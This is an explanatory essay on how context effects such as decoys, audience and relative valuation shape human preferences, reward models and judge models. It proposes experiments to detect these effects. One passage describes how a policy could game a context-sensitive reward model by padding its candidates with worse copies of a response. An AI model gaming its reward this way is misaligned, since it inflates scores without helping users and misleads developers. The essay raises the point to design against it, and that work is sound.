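Suppose a user asks how to fix a software bug. Response A gives a thorough fix in four steps, response B gives a different, quicker fix, and response C copies A but omits a step. In a decoy effect, adding C would make people choose A more often. C doesn't change whether A or B fixes the bug, so it shouldn't change their scores. But suppose C also includes a correct warning that B's fix deletes the user's files. B's score should then fall, because C provides information about what B does. An alternative should affect another response's score only when it provides such information, not when it just makes that response look better by comparison.

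A developer who hides the alternatives loses both effects. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested this on Jev, the model that picks from a list of options. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, adding options had almost no effect on the relative scores of the others. But Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than when it chose from the whole list. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Jev sorts texts into categories, so the drop in accuracy could be quite different for a model that scores responses.

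Suppose a pediatrician and a ten-year-old both ask how much of a painkiller a child can take. The pediatrician can use a dose in milligrams per kilogram, but the ten-year-old needs plain words and probably advice to ask an adult. The reader matters here because the same answer would not help them both equally. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest mark for audience fit to both jargon aimed at a lay patient and oversimplification aimed at a clinician. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark, calls for clear language for lay users and standard clinical terms for professionals. It also penalizes talking down to lay users, so a simpler answer isn't always better for them. The facts have to be right for everyone, so the reader should affect the score for presentation but not the score for accuracy.

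The last case is a mediocre answer among terrible ones. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers worth 4, 1, 1 and 1 out of 10. If it has to show one of them, it should show the 4, and a ranking is enough to find it. But if it could try again or admit that it doesn't know, it also matters that a 4 is poor. Range normalization would give the 4 a value of 1, but it would give a 10 in its place the same value. GRPO would likewise give either answer an advantage of 1.73. This may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to move the policy toward its better answers, but not when deciding whether an answer is good enough to show.

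*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets a judge declare no preference between two solutions, partly because both may be equally wrong. That option doesn't help here because the 4 is better than the others. The developer needs a score that means the same thing whatever the other answers are, but pairwise training doesn't determine the constant added to all scores for a prompt.

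### Copying context effects into the score

Developers could handle context in at least four ways. The most literal is a reward model that takes the whole set of options as input and reproduces the context effects that people show. This makes sense when the goal is to predict behavior. If a writing tool shows a user four drafts and its developer wants to predict which one she will pick, a model that includes the decoy effect should do better than one that leaves it out.

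Reproducing this effect makes much less sense for training a policy, because the policy could exploit it. If a slightly worse copy of a response raises that response's score, a policy that writes several candidates can increase its score by adding worse copies, which doesn't help the user. Such scores would also be hard to reuse, because a response's score would change whenever the developer compared it with a different set of responses.

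### Modeling context effects and removing them

A developer could instead include context effects when fitting people's choices and leave them out of the final score. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a choice model that could support this. The model splits an option's value into an intrinsic part and adjustments for every other option, every pair of other options, and so on. The decoy effect is a positive adjustment from one inferior option. The compromise effect, in which a middle option gains from having an extreme option on either side, is an adjustment from a pair.

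Suppose people choose A and B equally often when offered only those two. When a decoy similar to A is added to the menu, 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose the decoy. A model with fixed scores, fitted only to the larger menu, would score A above B by ln(60/30), or 0.69. A model with data from both menus could attribute the 0.69 difference to the decoy and give A and B the same intrinsic value.

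However, this approach requires the developer to vary what annotators see and keep a record of it. If every menu included the decoy, an intrinsic gap of 0.69 with no decoy effect would fit the choices as well as an intrinsic gap of 0 with a decoy effect of 0.69.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tried something similar on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Bradley-Terry scores made contests between closely related models look too even. For example, the scores of other models implied that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of non-tied votes, but it won 64.7%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. This is likely because similar answers differ in only a few details,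 so the better one is easier to see.

The researchers kept one score per model and added a few multipliers for pairs of related models. This roughly halved the error in the odds between related models and barely changed the ranking. But multipliers from older data tended to overcorrect when applied to newer votes, so a developer might have to re-estimate them regularly. It is also unclear whether reward models need them. In a set of human judgments about summaries, the multiplier for two summaries from the same policy was 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

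Deciding which effects to remove is harder. Choices alone don't show which effects are mistakes and which reflect a person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations can't always rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Someone has to decide that the decoy effect is a mistake and that hunger is not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid part of the modeling by changing the question or training the annotators, but they also have to decide which preferences to encourage.

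### Scoring attributes separately

Another option is to score attributes such as accuracy and clarity separately, then combine the scores using weights that can depend on the context. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one gets 8 out of 10 for plain language and the other gets 2. If the weight on plain language is 0.5 for a child and −0.2 for a clinician, the plainer answer scores 3 points higher for the child and 1.2 points lower for the clinician. The main advantage of this approach is that people can inspect the weights and object to them.

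Developers already have several ways to score attributes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes medical criteria that add or subtract points when a response meets them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a judge compare options on one attribute at a time, about 30 times per option, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts count. Asking the judge for a score from 0 to 5 instead was faster, but the scores were more likely to drift from one option to the next.

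*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) shows how a model could learn how context affects each attribute. In the paper's example, a robot works near a stove. Its owner always wants it to be safe, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The researchers showed people two situations and asked in which one the robot better respected a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The model learned from the answers to treat all distances as equal when the stove was off.

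In simulations, this method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many preference comparisons. Twelve people also used it successfully to teach their own preferences. But each simulated task had only three features, while a written answer has many, and nobody has a complete list of them.

The main weakness is in how the scores are combined. An exact dose may be dangerous without a warning about drug interactions, and the warning may be useless without the dose, so adding up points for each would misjudge an answer that had only one. Scores for different attributes also need a common scale, which separate comparisons don't provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people may have no fixed rate for trading some values against others, and any set of weights imposes one.

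### Training on brain signals

The most direct way to copy human valuation would be to train on the brain activity that produces it. This is still a proposal. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls it reinforcement learning from human brain. The policy would be trained to maximize

reward model's score + α · B − β · (penalty for moving away from the starting model)

Here B is a number calculated from activity in a region such as vmPFC while a person reads the response, and α is its weight. At best, brain activity contains information that labels leave out. For example, developers could use a signal of confidence to give less weight to an annotator who was guessing.

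Some evidence suggests that useful signals exist. Rouse and colleagues predicted monkeys' choices from OFC neurons better than chance, even when both options offered the same amount of juice. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the proposal in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten people rated AI-generated images as satisfactory or not while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The best decoder predicted the ratings with about 81% accuracy. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system generated a new image.

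This experiment did not train a reward model. The researchers also discarded trials on which people rated the same image inconsistently, which is where brain signals could add most to a label. Because the decoder learned to predict ratings, it can't show that brain activity contains information that the ratings lack. The decoder was meant to help people who can't easily speak or type, and a decoded rating would be valuable to them.

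Scaling this up would be difficult. Nobody can record a person's response to every text a policy writes, so a network would have to predict B for new texts. That network would be another reward model, with the same generalization problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many systems that use EEG to correct robots have to adjust to each user, which makes them hard to use widely.

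The main weakness is that brain signals include context effects too. In the experiment on bundles, for example, vmPFC rescaled values for each kind of option. A reward model trained on that signal would learn the rescaling, and the developer would then have to work out how to remove it.

### A transfer test for reward models

Experiments could show which of these problems reward models have. One would adapt the transfer test that Hayes and colleagues gave to language models.

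Researchers could write responses with a known number of correct facts. One set would contain responses with 9 and 8 facts, and another would contain responses with 3 and 2. They would train one reward model only on comparisons within each set. They would train a second on the same comparisons plus some between the sets, but would not compare 8-fact responses with 3-fact responses until the test. Each test pair would appear twice, once with each response as the longer one.

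| Hypothesis | Trained within sets only | Trained with links between sets |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the number of facts | 8 beats 3 | 8 beats 3 |
| The model lacks the comparisons it needs | 3 can beat 8 | 8 beats 3 |
| The model learns relative value | 3 beats 8 | 3 beats 8 |
| The model relies on length | The longer response wins | The longer response wins |

The researchers should first generate the labels from the number of facts, so that annotators' context effects can't influence the result. They could then repeat the experiment with human labels. If 3 facts beat 8 only in the second experiment, the bias came from the annotators.

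### An added-option test for judge models

Bakshi and colleagues have already run one version of an added-option test. Four judge models chose among three answers, two of which sometimes came from closely related language models. Adding an answer from a related model shifted the log-odds away from the answer it resembled by 0.10 more than adding an unrelated answer of similar strength did. That is enough to raise the other original answer's chance of winning against the one it resembled from 50% to 52.5%. In comparisons within the same prompt, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero, though it was clear for two of the judges. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling different prompts can create an apparent effect even if the judge's odds never depend on the third answer.

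A test for normalization should therefore compare choices on the same prompt. It should show each set of answers several times in every order, to separate real shifts from position effects and random variation. Suppose two answers have qualities of 10 and 8, and an unrelated third answer has a quality of 1. The researchers would first improve the third answer to 7. They would then replace it with another answer of quality 7 that closely resembles the 8 but is worse in every way. The table shows what should happen to the odds of choosing the 10 over the 8.

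| Hypothesis | Third answer improves from 1 to 7 | Third answer resembles the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | No change | No change |
| Divisive normalization | Closer to even | No change |
| Range normalization | Further from even | No change |
| Similar answers split the votes | No change | Shift toward the 10 |
| Decoy effect | No change | Shift toward the 8 |

### A new-combination test

Researchers could test whether a reward model can value new combinations by leaving one out of the training data. For example, the data could contain medical and legal questions from both experts and children, but tax questions only from experts. The experts would always prefer technical answers and the children plain ones. The researchers would then test the model on a tax question from a child.

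A reward model should score the plain answer higher if it learned what each kind of reader needs, and the technical answer higher if it learned to favor technical answers about tax. If it only memorized its training pairs, it should do no better than chance.

To test whether the model values answers through reasons, a harder version would add a reader who never appears in the preference data, such as a nurse who has to read the answer aloud over a bad phone line. She is an expert, but short, plain sentences would serve her better. A model that applies a fixed rule about experts should choose the technical answer, while one that infers the answer's purpose should choose the plain one. Researchers should run the same test on the underlying language model, which may have learned about such situations before any preference training.

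### A proxy swap

Researchers can test for surface proxies by changing a feature while keeping quality fixed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports such a test on judge models, with pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had what looked like citations. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek chose it about half the time. Source labels alone had a strong influence, so extra length didn't explain the effect.

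For a reward model, the researchers would compare the scores for an answer with and without decorative citations, and repeat the test for different users. If the score depends only on quality, the citations should not raise it for any user. If the model uses citations as a surface proxy for quality, they should raise the score by about the same amount for every user. The researchers should then replace the decorative citations with real sources that support the answer. If the score reflects what sources are for, it should rise more for a user who says she needs to check the answer than for one who only wants a quick reply.
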